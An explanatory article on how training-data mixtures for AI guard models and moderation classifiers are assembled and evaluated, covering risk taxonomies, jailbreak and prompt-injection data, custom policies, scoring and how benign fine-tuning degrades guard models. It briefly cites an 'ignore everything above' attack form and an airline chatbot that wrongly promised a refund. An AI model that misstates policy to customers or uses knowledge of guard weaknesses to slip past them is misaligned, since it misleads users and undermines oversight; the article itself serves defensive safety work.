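# How training data is mixed for AI safety classifiers and content moderation models

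## What is a guard model, and what data is it trained on?

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a message, an AI system's answer or an AI agent's action breaks a safety policy. Companies that run chatbots and agents use one alongside the main model, which does what the user asked, and rely on its verdicts to block, log or let through what it checks. Most guard models are language models, usually small ones, that developers have retrained for this job on ten thousand to tens of millions of labelled examples. These examples come from many sources. The mixture is the set of sources and the share each one has, and a component is a source or kind of data in the mixture. The mixture explains much of what a guard model flags and misses.

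A guard model can check the user's prompt before it reaches the main model and stop a harmful request before the main model spends any computation on it. It can also check the response, which catches harm that wasn't evident from the prompt, but only after the answer has been written. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) therefore describes a variant that checks the response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the main model is still writing. Agents can browse, run code and send email, and some of their actions can't be undone. For this reason, *SingGuard-NSFA*, by Ant Group's SingGuard Team (2026), checks the request before the agent acts and keeps the response check as a backstop for attacks that arrive later, such as in a web page that a tool returns.

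A training example for a guard model consists of content, a policy and the correct label, as *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates. Its policy is a numbered list of forbidden categories, including violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning, with a description of what each covers. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the correct label for the message is "safe". The assistant replies that the user should go to the zoo and steal one, and the correct label for the reply is "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning.

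### From language model to classifier

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. To make a classifier, developers join the policy and the content into one text and train the model to predict the verdict as the next token. Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a Russian and English guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, computes the loss only on the verdict and the marker that ends the output, so the model isn't trained to predict the message itself.

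The verdict need not be a bare yes or no. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a three-billion-parameter guard model from the French company Mistral AI that answers a question such as whether a text promotes violence. They take the raw scores the model gives to the tokens "yes" and "no" and turn them into a number between 0 and 1:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

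Anything above 0.5 counts as a violation. An operator who wants to catch more can lower that threshold and accept more false alarms.

Much of this ability comes from the data. Before safety training, Shieldstral's base model flagged no violations in a test of fine-grained policies. After fine-tuning on public safety datasets alone, it caught 46% of them. The fine-tuning method mattered far less. Calvi and colleagues compared LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small set of added weights, with updating all the weights, and the scores were within a point of each other. Alongside ordinary fine-tuning, the SingGuard Team also uses a method that takes less compute. They freeze the language model and train small classifiers on its internal representation of the text, which gives a verdict in about 50 milliseconds.

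### From fixed labels to written policies

Before guard models, platforms used moderation classifiers to screen posts and comments. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the one OpenAI built. It scored each text on eight labels: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and the most severe forms of the first three. The labels were built into the model, so a customer who defined hate differently could change a threshold but could not give the classifier a new definition.

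Inan and colleagues at Meta listed several problems with using such tools to moderate a chatbot. The tools did not separate the user's risk from the assistant's, though users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. Each tool enforced one fixed policy. Customers could use the tools only through a paid API and could not retrain them, and the underlying models were small. Meta built Llama Guard from a seven-billion-parameter language model and included the policy as text in the input. It released the model and its weights in December 2023.

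A model that receives a policy can still ignore it, so the Llama Guard team changed some training examples to teach the model to follow the policy. In some, they deleted random categories from the policy that the content did not violate. In others, they deleted every category the content did violate and changed the label to "safe", so a model that had only memorised what harmful text looks like would get these examples wrong. The dataset was small by later standards, with 13,997 prompts and their responses. Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe systems for weaknesses) labelled them by hand, and a quarter were used for evaluation. The categories were also uneven, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 89 on suicide and self-harm.

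Some current guard models let developers supply their own written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two open-weight models, of 20 and 120 billion parameters, that reason from the developer's policy before labeling content. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* gives the commercial reason for custom policies, which is that the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) also accepts a custom policy, and takes images as well as text. The Qwen Team kept a fixed list of categories but added a third verdict, "controversial", which each operator can treat as safe or unsafe. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* follows an older design and returns one binary verdict, with no category or explanation.

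### How to score a guard model

Positive examples, or positives, are labeled harmful or attack. Negatives are labeled harmless. *AprielGuard* (ServiceNow's SLAM Lab, 2025) distinguishes harm from attack. For example, an instruction to ignore everything above and reply with a greeting has the form of an attack but requests nothing harmful.

Recall is the share of harmful items the guard model flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items the guard model wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of harmful items in the traffic the guard model receives in deployment.

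Suppose 100,000 messages arrive and 1% of them are harmful. The guard model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

Of the 2,880 flags, 900 are correct, a precision of about 31%. More than two-thirds of the flags are on harmless messages, even though the guard model's two headline rates look good. F1 is 46%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98%, but it is useless here because a program that never flags anything would score 99%.

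The general relation, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, is:

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

A guard model's precision depends on how much of the traffic is harmful, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. On a test set that is half harmful, a guard model with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate has a precision of 98% and an F1 of 94%. Most published scores come from test sets with a far higher share of harmful content than real traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. If 0.04% of 100,000 messages were harmful, the same model would catch 36 of the 40 harmful messages but raise about 2,000 false alarms, so its precision would be below 2%.

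Small differences in the false positive rate therefore have a large effect on precision. NVIDIA estimated that rate for Nemotron 3.5 on three general benchmarks of questions about images, assuming that every item in them is harmless, and got 0.1%, 3% and 6%. In the 100,000-message example, with recall still at 90%, precision would be 90% at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 13% at a rate of 6%. Questions about diagrams and scanned documents are not chat traffic, so these results don't predict how the model would do on a live service, but they do make the 2% in the example look realistic.

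### What goes into the mixture

Developers draw on seven main components:

- General instruction data consists of ordinary requests and answers on any subject, the material that teaches a language model to follow instructions in the first place.
- Examples organised by risk carry labels from a risk taxonomy, a list of the harms or attacks a guard model is meant to recognise, with definitions.
- Hard negatives are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, such as the question of how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program), which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, use as an illustration.
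- Adversarial examples are inputs written to manipulate a model or to hide their intent from a guard model, and obfuscated examples have an altered surface, for instance through misspelling or character substitution.
- Synthetic data is text that a language model wrote or labelled, which developers use above all for harms too rare to collect from people.
- Tool-use traces record an agent's steps, including its tool calls and what the tools returned.
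- Reasoning traces are written explanations attached to labels, which the guard model learns to produce before its verdict.

The components overlap. For example, a harmless question that a language model has put inside a manipulative role-play is synthetic, adversarial and a hard negative, and Rao and colleagues have thousands of such examples. The shares of a mixture therefore need not add up to 100%, and removing one component usually removes part of another.

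Published training sets vary greatly in size. The table includes Roblox Guard 1.0, which Nandwana, Lim and colleagues built for the gaming platform Roblox and described in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). The AprielGuard total is the sum of the eight groups its developers list, and the shares of positives are calculated from each developer's counts.

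| Guard model | Training examples | Positives | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | about 10,500 | 48% of prompts | three quarters of 13,997 hand-labelled exchanges | Inan and colleagues |
| WildGuard (2024) | 86,759 | about half of the standalone prompts | 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt–response pairs | Rao and colleagues |
| AprielGuard (2025) | 327,714 | 46% (harmful, an attack, or both) | synthetic prompts and conversations | SLAM Lab |
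| Roblox Guard 1.0 (2025) | 384,233 | 56% | three public datasets and three synthetic ones | Nandwana and colleagues |
| SingGuard-NSFA (2026) | 935,405 queries; 274,034 responses | 46%; 43% | synthetic text in 133 languages, mostly by translation | SingGuard Team |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | over 1.19 million | not given | human-labelled and synthetic text, with translations | Qwen Team |
| Shieldstral (2026) | about 54.1 million | not given | pairings of a question with a text or image | Calvi and colleagues |

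The bottom row counts every pairing of content and question, so it does not mean that Mistral gathered 600 times as much text as the WildGuard team. Calvi and colleagues pair one piece of harmful content with several questions, some that it violates and some that it does not, and they duplicate the positives with new wording to keep the classes balanced. Similarly, a multilingual set counts a sentence in 40 languages 40 times. The rows also overlap, since Roblox Guard 1.0's training data includes nearly all of WildGuard's.

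The share of positives varies less across the table than dataset size does. Wherever the counts allow a calculation, positives make up roughly half of the examples, compared with 1% or much less in real traffic. Developers raise the share on purpose, because a random sample of real messages would contain almost no harmful examples to learn from. Markov and colleagues used their current classifier to select messages that it rated as likely harmful or could not classify confidently, and collected up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling would have.

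### Which developers publish their mixtures

Full disclosure of training data is uncommon, but WildGuard is an exception. The Allen Institute for AI released its weights and labelled dataset together (Dziri, 2024, *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*), and the accompanying paper gives the number of examples from each source. Of the ten other moderation tools that Rao and colleagues compared at the time, two had public training data.

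Several newer developers publish counts of their training data. Nandwana and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown among the recent models here, by source, by label and by whether an explanation is attached. The SingGuard Team gives counts per type of risk, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* gives them per harm category. The AprielGuard counts separate harmful from harmless, attack from non-attack, and conversation from standalone prompt. They don't list agent workflows, which the model is advertised for, so the share of agent workflows in the data is unknown.

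Other developers disclose less about their training data. The Qwen Team breaks its data down by language (27% Chinese, 22% English) but doesn't say how much of it people labelled, though it has released a test set publicly. NVIDIA names its sources, some of them internal, but says only that the data contains fewer than a million images and fewer than a billion tokens of text.

The weights of Mistral's Shieldstral are free to download under a permissive licence, and the technical report explains in detail how the data was constructed, including the instructions given to the language model that rewrote safe texts into unsafe ones. The report splits the 54.1 million examples into 45.2 million from open-source text datasets, 4.4 million synthetic ones and 4.5 million with images, but it does not name any training dataset or give its share. An outside team could imitate the method but could not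 rebuild the mixture, or remove one source to measure its contribution. The missing names also make the scores harder to interpret. Calvi and colleagues state that they kept all evaluation examples out of training, but several of their benchmarks belong to datasets that also have a training portion, and readers cannot tell which of those portions went into the 45.2 million.

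## How does the list of risks shape the training data?

A risk taxonomy lists what a guard model should catch, and it also serves as a sampling plan for the training data. Developers set a quota of examples for each category or sub-category, then collect or generate text until they have filled it. A risk that isn't on the list has no quota, so examples of it get into the data only by chance.

*SingGuard* (2026), which describes a text and image guard model from the Ant Group team behind SingGuard-NSFA, follows such a plan closely. Its taxonomy divides eight broad dimensions into more than 80 specific risk types. To build a test set, the team had language models propose keywords for the specific risks and ended up with 2,124. They matched existing safety data to the keywords and searched public datasets and the web for more examples where a keyword had too few. For the training data, they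 again extracted keywords for each specific risk and had language models write harmful and harmless texts around them.

Risks missing from the list will also be missing from the training data. *Poly-Guard* (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and generated more than 100,000 examples from them. Most of the documents came from Western institutions and global platforms, and the dataset lacks risks specific to other regions. Generating more examples from the same rules would not add those risks.

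A category can also be on the list and still have no examples in the data. Roblox's taxonomy has 25 categories, including some that few other lists contain, such as directing users off the platform. When Nandwana and colleagues built a test set for it, staff tried to provoke violations by hand and policy experts labelled the results. Of the 892 violations in the set, 124 involve illegal or regulated goods and one involves intellectual property. Three categories, including religious content, have no violations in the set.

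Guard models trained on other lists of risks do badly on Roblox's test. WildGuard has an F1 of 75% on its own test of responses and 15% on Roblox's. Some of that drop comes from differences between the lists, since a response that breaks a Roblox rule on advertising can be acceptable under WildGuard's list. But an operator who has to enforce the advertising rule still needs a different model.

### What a finer list gains

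A category such as fraud may have plenty of examples, but hardly any in the language bankers use. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in finance, medicine and law. One of its examples is "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for its risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts in a valuation wants help misrepresenting assets, but a guard model that hasn't learned this meaning is unlikely to flag the question.

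Choi and colleagues used a taxonomy of 13 harm categories and a much finer list of 2,646 technical terms. They crawled Wikipedia for terms in the three fields, used a database to remove people, organisations and countries, and had GPT-4o drop terms with no link to harm. Three human reviewers then voted on the rest. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around each surviving term, using the Wikipedia abstract as background, and a language model turned Wikipedia articles into harmless prompts on the same subjects. The finished guard model answers only "safe" or "unsafe", so the team used the categories and terms only to build the training data.

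The team measured what each component contributed with an ablation, which retrains the model with one component removed. The full training set has 19,907 examples from the three fields, 27,887 from existing human-written safety datasets, and 8,859 "in-the-wild" examples, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. The table gives F1 in per cent, and the scores for public tests are averages over several tests.

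| Training data | Examples | Prompts, public tests | Prompts, own test | Responses, public tests | Responses, own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 56,653 | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |
| Without domain data | 36,746 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| Without in-the-wild data | 47,794 | 84.1 | 93.2 | 77.9 | 92.3 |
| Without human-written data | 28,766 | 81.3 | 93.4 | 73.9 | 92.3 |

Removing the domain data cut prompt F1 on the team's own test from 93.3% to 85.3%, close to WildGuard's 84.4%, and hardly changed scores on the public tests. Removing the human-written data lowered response F1 on the public tests from 78.5% to 73.9% and left prompt F1 on the specialist test unchanged. Removing the in-the-wild data had little effect, lowering scores by 1.6 points on public prompts and by less than one point elsewhere.

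Choi and colleagues don't mention replacing the removed examples, so each variant also trained on less data, about half as much for the variant without human-written text. Size alone can't explain the results, though. The variant with the fewest examples had the best prompt score on the specialist test, and the large losses were on the tests that most resembled the removed data.

The specialist test came out of the same pipeline as the domain data, although people with banking experience checked the finance labels. Part of the eight-point gain may therefore come from learning the pipeline's style rather than learning more about finance, medicine or law. The public tests have a similar problem, because the human-written component draws on two public datasets, Aegis 2.0 and HH-RLHF. One of the public tests is the test portion of Aegis 2.0, and another, BeaverTails, takes its prompts from HH-RLHF.

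Response F1 on the specialist test was 92.0% even without domain data, which is harder to explain. One possible reason is that Choi and colleagues used one language model to write compliant answers and another to write refusals, and a guard model can learn to tell an answer from a refusal without any specialist vocabulary.

### What a finer list costs

With a fixed number of training examples, each added category leaves fewer for the others. Ten thousand harmful examples split evenly give 10 categories 1,000 each, but give the 185 risk variants in SingGuard-NSFA only about 54 each. Test sets have the same problem. In Roblox's test set, eight of the 22 categories with any violations have fewer than ten examples, too few for a meaningful score per category.

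Labellers also disagree more often when they have more categories to choose from. Choi and colleagues had three language models label every example and kept it only if at least two chose exactly the same category. They therefore discarded examples that all three models labelled harmful but placed in three different categories. The rule removed 4.8% of the domain examples they had generated, probably including some harmful texts that fit several categories. The *SingGuard* team discarded an example if their models disagreed on whether it was safe, but if the models disagreed only on the category, the team sent it back as a hard case or used it as a seed for new examples.

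Mo, Wen and colleagues measured the disagreement on a larger scale in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026). They pooled 32,460 conversations from nine datasets, sorted them under 15 categories and had three commercial models label each one. The models agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 conversations (62%), and human annotators settled the rest. Of the unsafe conversations, 35% belonged to more than one category, so a rule that allowed only one category per conversation would have mislabelled or lost many of them.

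The guard models that Mo and colleagues trained on this data were also much better at detecting harm than at identifying its category. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fine-tuned on the pooled data reached an F1 of 91% on safe versus unsafe and 71% on the categories, with each category weighted equally. When the team tested models on two datasets held out of training, the best scores were 66% on safe versus unsafe and 31% on the categories. A fine-grained list of risks is therefore more reliable for planning data collection than for producing category labels that an operator can act on.

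### How to combine datasets whose labels disagree

Most developers use public datasets as well as their own, and each dataset comes with its own list of risks. One solution is to merge the labels into a single taxonomy, as *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) does for a training set of about 200,000 examples. For example, Mo and colleagues merged WildGuard's category for violence and physical harm with a BeaverTails category that also covers aiding and abetting. They concluded that mapping the old labels directly "introduces mismatch and noise", so they relabelled everything. The *SingGuard* team first mapped the old labels to the new categories, then had a language model check each one against the new definitions and relabelled those that failed. Their labelling system correctly classified examples as safe or unsafe slightly more than 90% of the time on a human-labelled set.

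The alternative is to keep each dataset's original labels and put its list of categories in the prompt, as Nandwana and colleagues did for Roblox Guard 1.0.

For example, suppose one dataset uses Roblox's list and another uses the 13 categories of Choi and colleagues, and both contain the message "It's easier to chat on another app. Look for me there under the same name." The message is a violation under Roblox's list because it directs users off the platform, but it is harmless under the other list because none of the 13 categories covers it.

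| Method | What the guard model receives | Correct label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Merge into the 13 categories | the message | safe |
| Merge into a longer list that includes off-platform contact | the message | unsafe |
| Keep native labels | the message and Roblox's list | unsafe |
| Keep native labels | the message and the 13 categories | safe |

If developers merge into the 13 categories, the guard model loses a rule that Roblox needs. If they merge into the longer list, they have to find and relabel every similar message in the other dataset, where the original labellers had no reason to mark it. Suppose they skip that step, and 300 copies of the message carry the label "unsafe" while 700 carry the label "safe". The copies are identical, so the model must assign all of them the same probability p of being unsafe. Its total loss on them is

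loss = −300·ln(p) − 700·ln(1 − p)

and this is lowest at p = 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard model lets the message through every time. The larger dataset has decided the outcome, although both datasets labelled the message correctly by their own rules.

With native labels, the input also contains the list, so the model can learn to answer "unsafe" under one list and "safe" under another. The inputs get longer, and the operator has to supply a policy. The labels must also follow from the written definitions, which is often hard to check. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) points out that most public benchmarks either don't disclose the guidelines their labellers followed or define their categories too loosely.

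With native labels, the model can also learn to answer without using the definitions. If each dataset always comes with its own list, few texts appear under two different lists, so the model can learn which answers are typical of each dataset instead. Nandwana and colleagues ran ablations on their synthetic data, written explanations and instruction format, but not on native labels, so it is unknown how much native labels helped.

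### Training on policies that contradict each other

Developers can prevent that shortcut by labelling the same text differently under different policies. Llama Guard's developers did this simply, by deleting categories from the policy and changing the labels to match. Chakrabarti and colleagues based their whole dataset on this method, which they call contradictory example training.

The policies covered seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. Each subject had a moderate policy and four variants that ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, each of these policies also had three to five further versions with small changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. One starting policy could therefore become 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same texts. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually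 looks like will get many of these labels wrong.

This works only if the policies are clear. If a policy vaguely bans offensive content, a model can do well with a general sense of what people find offensive. To find vague passages, the team had a language model reword each policy, then used an automated tool to label the same texts under both versions. People reviewed only the texts whose labels differed, and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 90%. The team also avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its writer intended, so their results apply mainly to rules about what a text explicitly contains.

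The resulting model, CoPE, has nine billion parameters. On hate speech it scored an F1 of 91%, against 87% for GPT-4o, and on harassment it scored 73%, against 30%. The test policies were absent from training, but they were variants of the same starting policies on the same seven subjects. On an outside dataset of hate speech, the two models tied at 84%. These results are good evidence that CoPE can apply a stricter or looser version of a familiar rule, but much weaker evidence that it can apply rules on new subjects.

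*SingGuard* went further in that direction. It widened, narrowed or added exemptions to existing rules, and relabelled the same content after each change. It also used a language model to invent rules outside the taxonomy, for example on health or legal advice, and varied the wording, number and titles of the rules so that the guard model could not rely on a fixed layout. On its test of changed rules, the trained guard model was 74% accurate, compared with 65% for the untrained base model.

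### DynaGuard: from harms to business rules

Many rules that companies want to enforce don't concern harm in the usual sense. Air Canada, for instance, had to honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly offered, and standard harm lists have no category for refunds. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) therefore built training data around business rules, such as accepting returns only within 60 days or not giving discounts.

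The team wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000, which they combined into 40,000 policies, typically with three or four rules each. Language models also wrote conversations that follow or break each policy. Because models judge one rule more reliably than a long policy, GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time. Human annotators agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample of 743 weighted towards difficult cases. The main training mixture has 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from four public safety datasets, whose labels the team rewrote as short policies, such as a ban on content that promotes hate speech. None of the rules in the 543 test examples appears in the training data.

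Hoover and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on different mixtures to see what each half contributes. They also put each trained version through a round of reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples from the same sources. The table gives F1 in per cent on WildGuard's safety test and on DynaBench, the team's own test of custom policies.

| Training examples | WildGuard | DynaBench |
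|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 safety | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| 40,000 custom policy | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| 20,000 of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 40,000 of each | 74.5 | 71.8 |

The policy examples raised the safety score by 27 points, although they contain no list of harms, while the safety examples raised the policy score by less than 7. Learning to apply arbitrary rules therefore improved safety classification much more than the reverse. Still, each type of data did best on its own test. At the same total size, the even mixture of the two scored about 2 points lower on safety than safety data alone, and about 9 points lower on custom policies than policy data alone. Doubling the size of the even mixture recovered 5 of those 9 points but lowered the safety score by nearly 3.

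### How well do guard models apply unfamiliar rules?

Keeping test rules out of training is a weaker check if the same people wrote both sets in the same style. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a separate dataset from records of AI agents at work. In some examples, the record stays the same and only the policy changes, so an action that was allowed becomes a violation. DynaGuard's eight-billion-parameter model was right 80.1% of the time on DynaBench but only 64.1% of the time on this test, where guessing would give 50%.

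Feng and colleagues' model of the same size shows the reverse pattern, scoring 89.5% on their own test and 76.8% on DynaBench. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 82.6% on their own test but 51.4% on DynaBench, barely better than guessing. A small model can evidently learn to handle the policies in its own dataset without learning to apply policies in general. *UniGuard* (2026) reports something similar for another model of that size. Adding policies from one benchmark's training portion raised the model's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but brought only minor gains on two others.

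Training on varied policies clearly helps, and it does much more than adding a policy to the prompt of a model that has learned a fixed list of risks. When Feng and colleagues gave DynaBench's policies to the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, it caught about 2% of the violations. It is not yet known which features of the training data matter most, and Feng and colleagues call for controlled ablations.

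OpenAI has published little about the data behind gpt-oss-safeguard, its guard model for custom policies. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the training of Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which the open models are based. That training began with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, which rewarded the model for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI's technical report adds that the company started from its gpt-oss models and used no additional biological or cybersecurity data, but did include examples in which system, developer and user instructions conflict. Neither document gives the number of examples or policies.

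The published scores suggest that the training improved policy-following in particular. On an internal test that counts an answer only if it is right under every policy supplied, the larger model scored 46.3%, up from 32.5% for the model it started from. On ToxicChat, a public test of user prompts, its F1 rose by less than 3 points. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company with a stable policy and enough labelled examples may therefore do better with a dedicated classifier, while a model trained on varied policies is most useful where the rules change often or examples are scarce.

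## Does general instruction data help or harm a guard model?

Developers can add general instruction data, such as a request to name the primary colours and its answer, to a guard model's training mixture for two purposes. The output the model is trained to produce for this data depends on the purpose.

| Purpose | What the guard model receives | Correct output in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples | a policy and the request to name the primary colours | "safe" |
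| Replay | the request alone | "Red, yellow and blue" |

Harmless examples teach a guard model to recognize ordinary traffic and let it through. Replay means mixing old material into new training so that the model keeps its existing abilities. Fine-tuning on one narrow task can erode the base model's language and instruction-following abilities, which a guard model needs if it has to read a customer's policy, perhaps in several languages, and answer in a set format.

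Guard model developers have directly tested the use of harmless examples, but the evidence for replay is more indirect and comes mostly from chat models. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) found that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model followed instructions less accurately after fine-tuning on a specialised task, with the largest drops after training on reasoning and medicine. Merging the fine-tuned and original weights recovered most of the loss without replay. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) warns that extra safety training can also make a chat model less useful in general, partly through forgetting.

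Developers can also avoid forgetting by freezing the model's weights. To cover a new risk, the SingGuard Team add another small classifier to their frozen model, so its existing verdicts don't change. *SingGuard-NSFA* applies the same method to Llama Guard 3. With the added classifiers, Llama Guard 3 outscored every other guard model built outside the team on the team's three tests of agent security.

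### GuardSet: ordinary questions as harmless examples

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* has the clearest test of general data as harmless examples. Its guard model, GuardAdvisor, gives a verdict and a short explanation. The system then adds the explanation to the user's prompt as advice to the main model, without blocking anything. The training data, GuardSet, draws on more than 55 public datasets. The group sizes below are sums of the paper's counts for each dataset.

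| Group | Examples | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, reasoning and instructions | 82,328 | 41% | harmless |
| Harmless text with added noise | 9,200 | 5% | harmless |
| Requests that test a chatbot's honesty | 5,082 | 3% | harmless |
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules) | 52,797 | 26% | harmful |
| Toxic or dangerous requests | 46,871 | 23% | harmful |
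| Privacy violations | 4,036 | 2% | harmful |
| Total | 200,314 | 100% | |

The general group includes school science, mathematics, programming contests, trivia and 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset from Stanford. For the noisy group, the team altered harmless text, for example by spacing out the letters of a word. Without such examples, a guard model could learn to treat strange spelling as a sign of an attack. The honesty group contains requests that a chatbot can't truthfully fulfil, such as showing live weather.

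The team fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on most of this data, then used reinforcement learning. Another language model rewarded GuardAdvisor if its verdict was correct and its explanation matched. In the table, an answer also counts as correct only if the explanation fits the verdict.

| Training | Accuracy on harmless items | Accuracy on harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
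| Plus reinforcement learning with 1 new harmless dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with 7 new harmless datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| The same, with balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% |

Fine-tuning on a mixture with tens of thousands of ordinary questions still left GuardAdvisor wrong on 31% of harmless items. As more of the same data was added, accuracy rose on harmful items and fell on harmless ones, and the average hardly moved. About 70% of the harmless test items come from ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set, whose prompts have little in common with exam questions. GuardSet also takes its harmless and harmful examples from almost entirely different datasets, so a model can separate many of them by recognising the source.

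Accuracy on harmless items rose when the team added harmless datasets that were absent from fine-tuning, which suggests that variety matters more than volume. But the table has no row for reinforcement learning without new datasets, so the effect of the new data can't be separated from the effect of reinforcement learning. The team report that when the harmless data in reinforcement learning resembled the fine-tuning data, the model earned nearly perfect rewards in training but then did worse on harmless test items. They give no figures for this, and they don't explain how they balanced the categories. They also didn't remove the noisy or honesty examples to see what each contributed.

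Despite the gain, the final model misses six times as many harmful messages as the fine-tuned model. If 1% of 100,000 messages are harmful and every error in the table counts as a wrong verdict, the fine-tuned model would miss about 22 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 30,700 harmless ones. The final model would miss about 140 and wrongly flag about 4,900. Most operators would probably still prefer the final model, especially when a flag only adds advice to the prompt. Its average accuracy of 90.5% is level with WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian on the same test, although those two only had to choose between harmful and harmless.

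A guard model can also be trained without ordinary questions. For each type of risk, SingGuard-NSFA's small classifiers learn from hard negatives, harmful examples of other risks, and "general benign samples". The team drew these samples from their own synthetic data, in which language models had written every harmless text to closely resemble an example of some risk. For the prompt-injection classifier, a "general" example may therefore be a harmless question that resembles a request for malware. The team didn't test whether adding ordinary chat would lower false alarms further.

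### When Safety Geometry Collapses: further training on harmless text

Companies may want to adapt a finished guard model to their own field, and harmless text from that field is the easiest data to find. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data with three guard models: Granite Guardian 3.0 (two billion parameters), Llama Guard 3 (eight billion) and WildGuard (seven billion). They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 2,000 random Alpaca examples for three passes, with 32 examples per update and fewer than 200 updates in total.

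They then gave the models 20 harmful prompts and searched the outputs for keywords signaling refusal or compliance. They also compared the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts. In the table, similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a model's arrangement of the prompts matches the original model's. Separation is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless representations, divided by the spread within the two groups. The repair is Hossain and colleagues' proposed change to the fine-tuning.

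| Guard model | Version | Refusals | Neither refusal nor compliance | Similarity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | original | 85% | 15% | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| | after Alpaca | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Alpaca with repair | 75% | 20% | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3 | original | 5% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| | after Alpaca | 15% | 75% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| | Alpaca with repair | 25% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.54 |
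| WildGuard | original | 35% | 65% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | after Alpaca | 5% | 90% | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| | Alpaca with repair | 20% | 80% | 0.86 | 1.08 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data can destroy a guard model's protection, and that guard models are more fragile than chat models, whose refusals dropped by about 55 points in earlier work. They propose that guard models store the distinction between harmful and harmless in a few internal directions, which makes classification efficient but also means that a small change to those directions does great damage. In Granite Guardian, 77% of the internal change fell within the directions they had identified as important for safety.

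The refusal figures are weak evidence for this, because a guard model is meant to give a verdict such as "unsafe", not to refuse. The original Llama Guard 3 "refused" only 5% of the harmful prompts, yet it correctly identified 96% of the harmful items in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, so the keyword search evidently misses most of its verdicts. After the Alpaca training, its refusals rose from one prompt in 20 to three in 20.

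Granite Guardian's collapse looks more dramatic, but it may reflect a numerical fault. Its similarity and separation were both exactly 0.00 after fewer than 200 updates to a small set of added weights. A fault that turned the model's internal values into zeros would produce the same scores and equally useless outputs. The explanation is also hard to test from the results. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 had similar separation scores before fine-tuning (0.68 and 0.62), and Hossain and colleagues report no other measurement from that stage that would have predicted which one would collapse.

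A larger test on WildGuard used prompts from four public benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. After the Alpaca training, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% overall, with increases on all four benchmarks. This makes it plausible that the training did some real damage, though the test still doesn't measure how often WildGuard's verdicts are correct.

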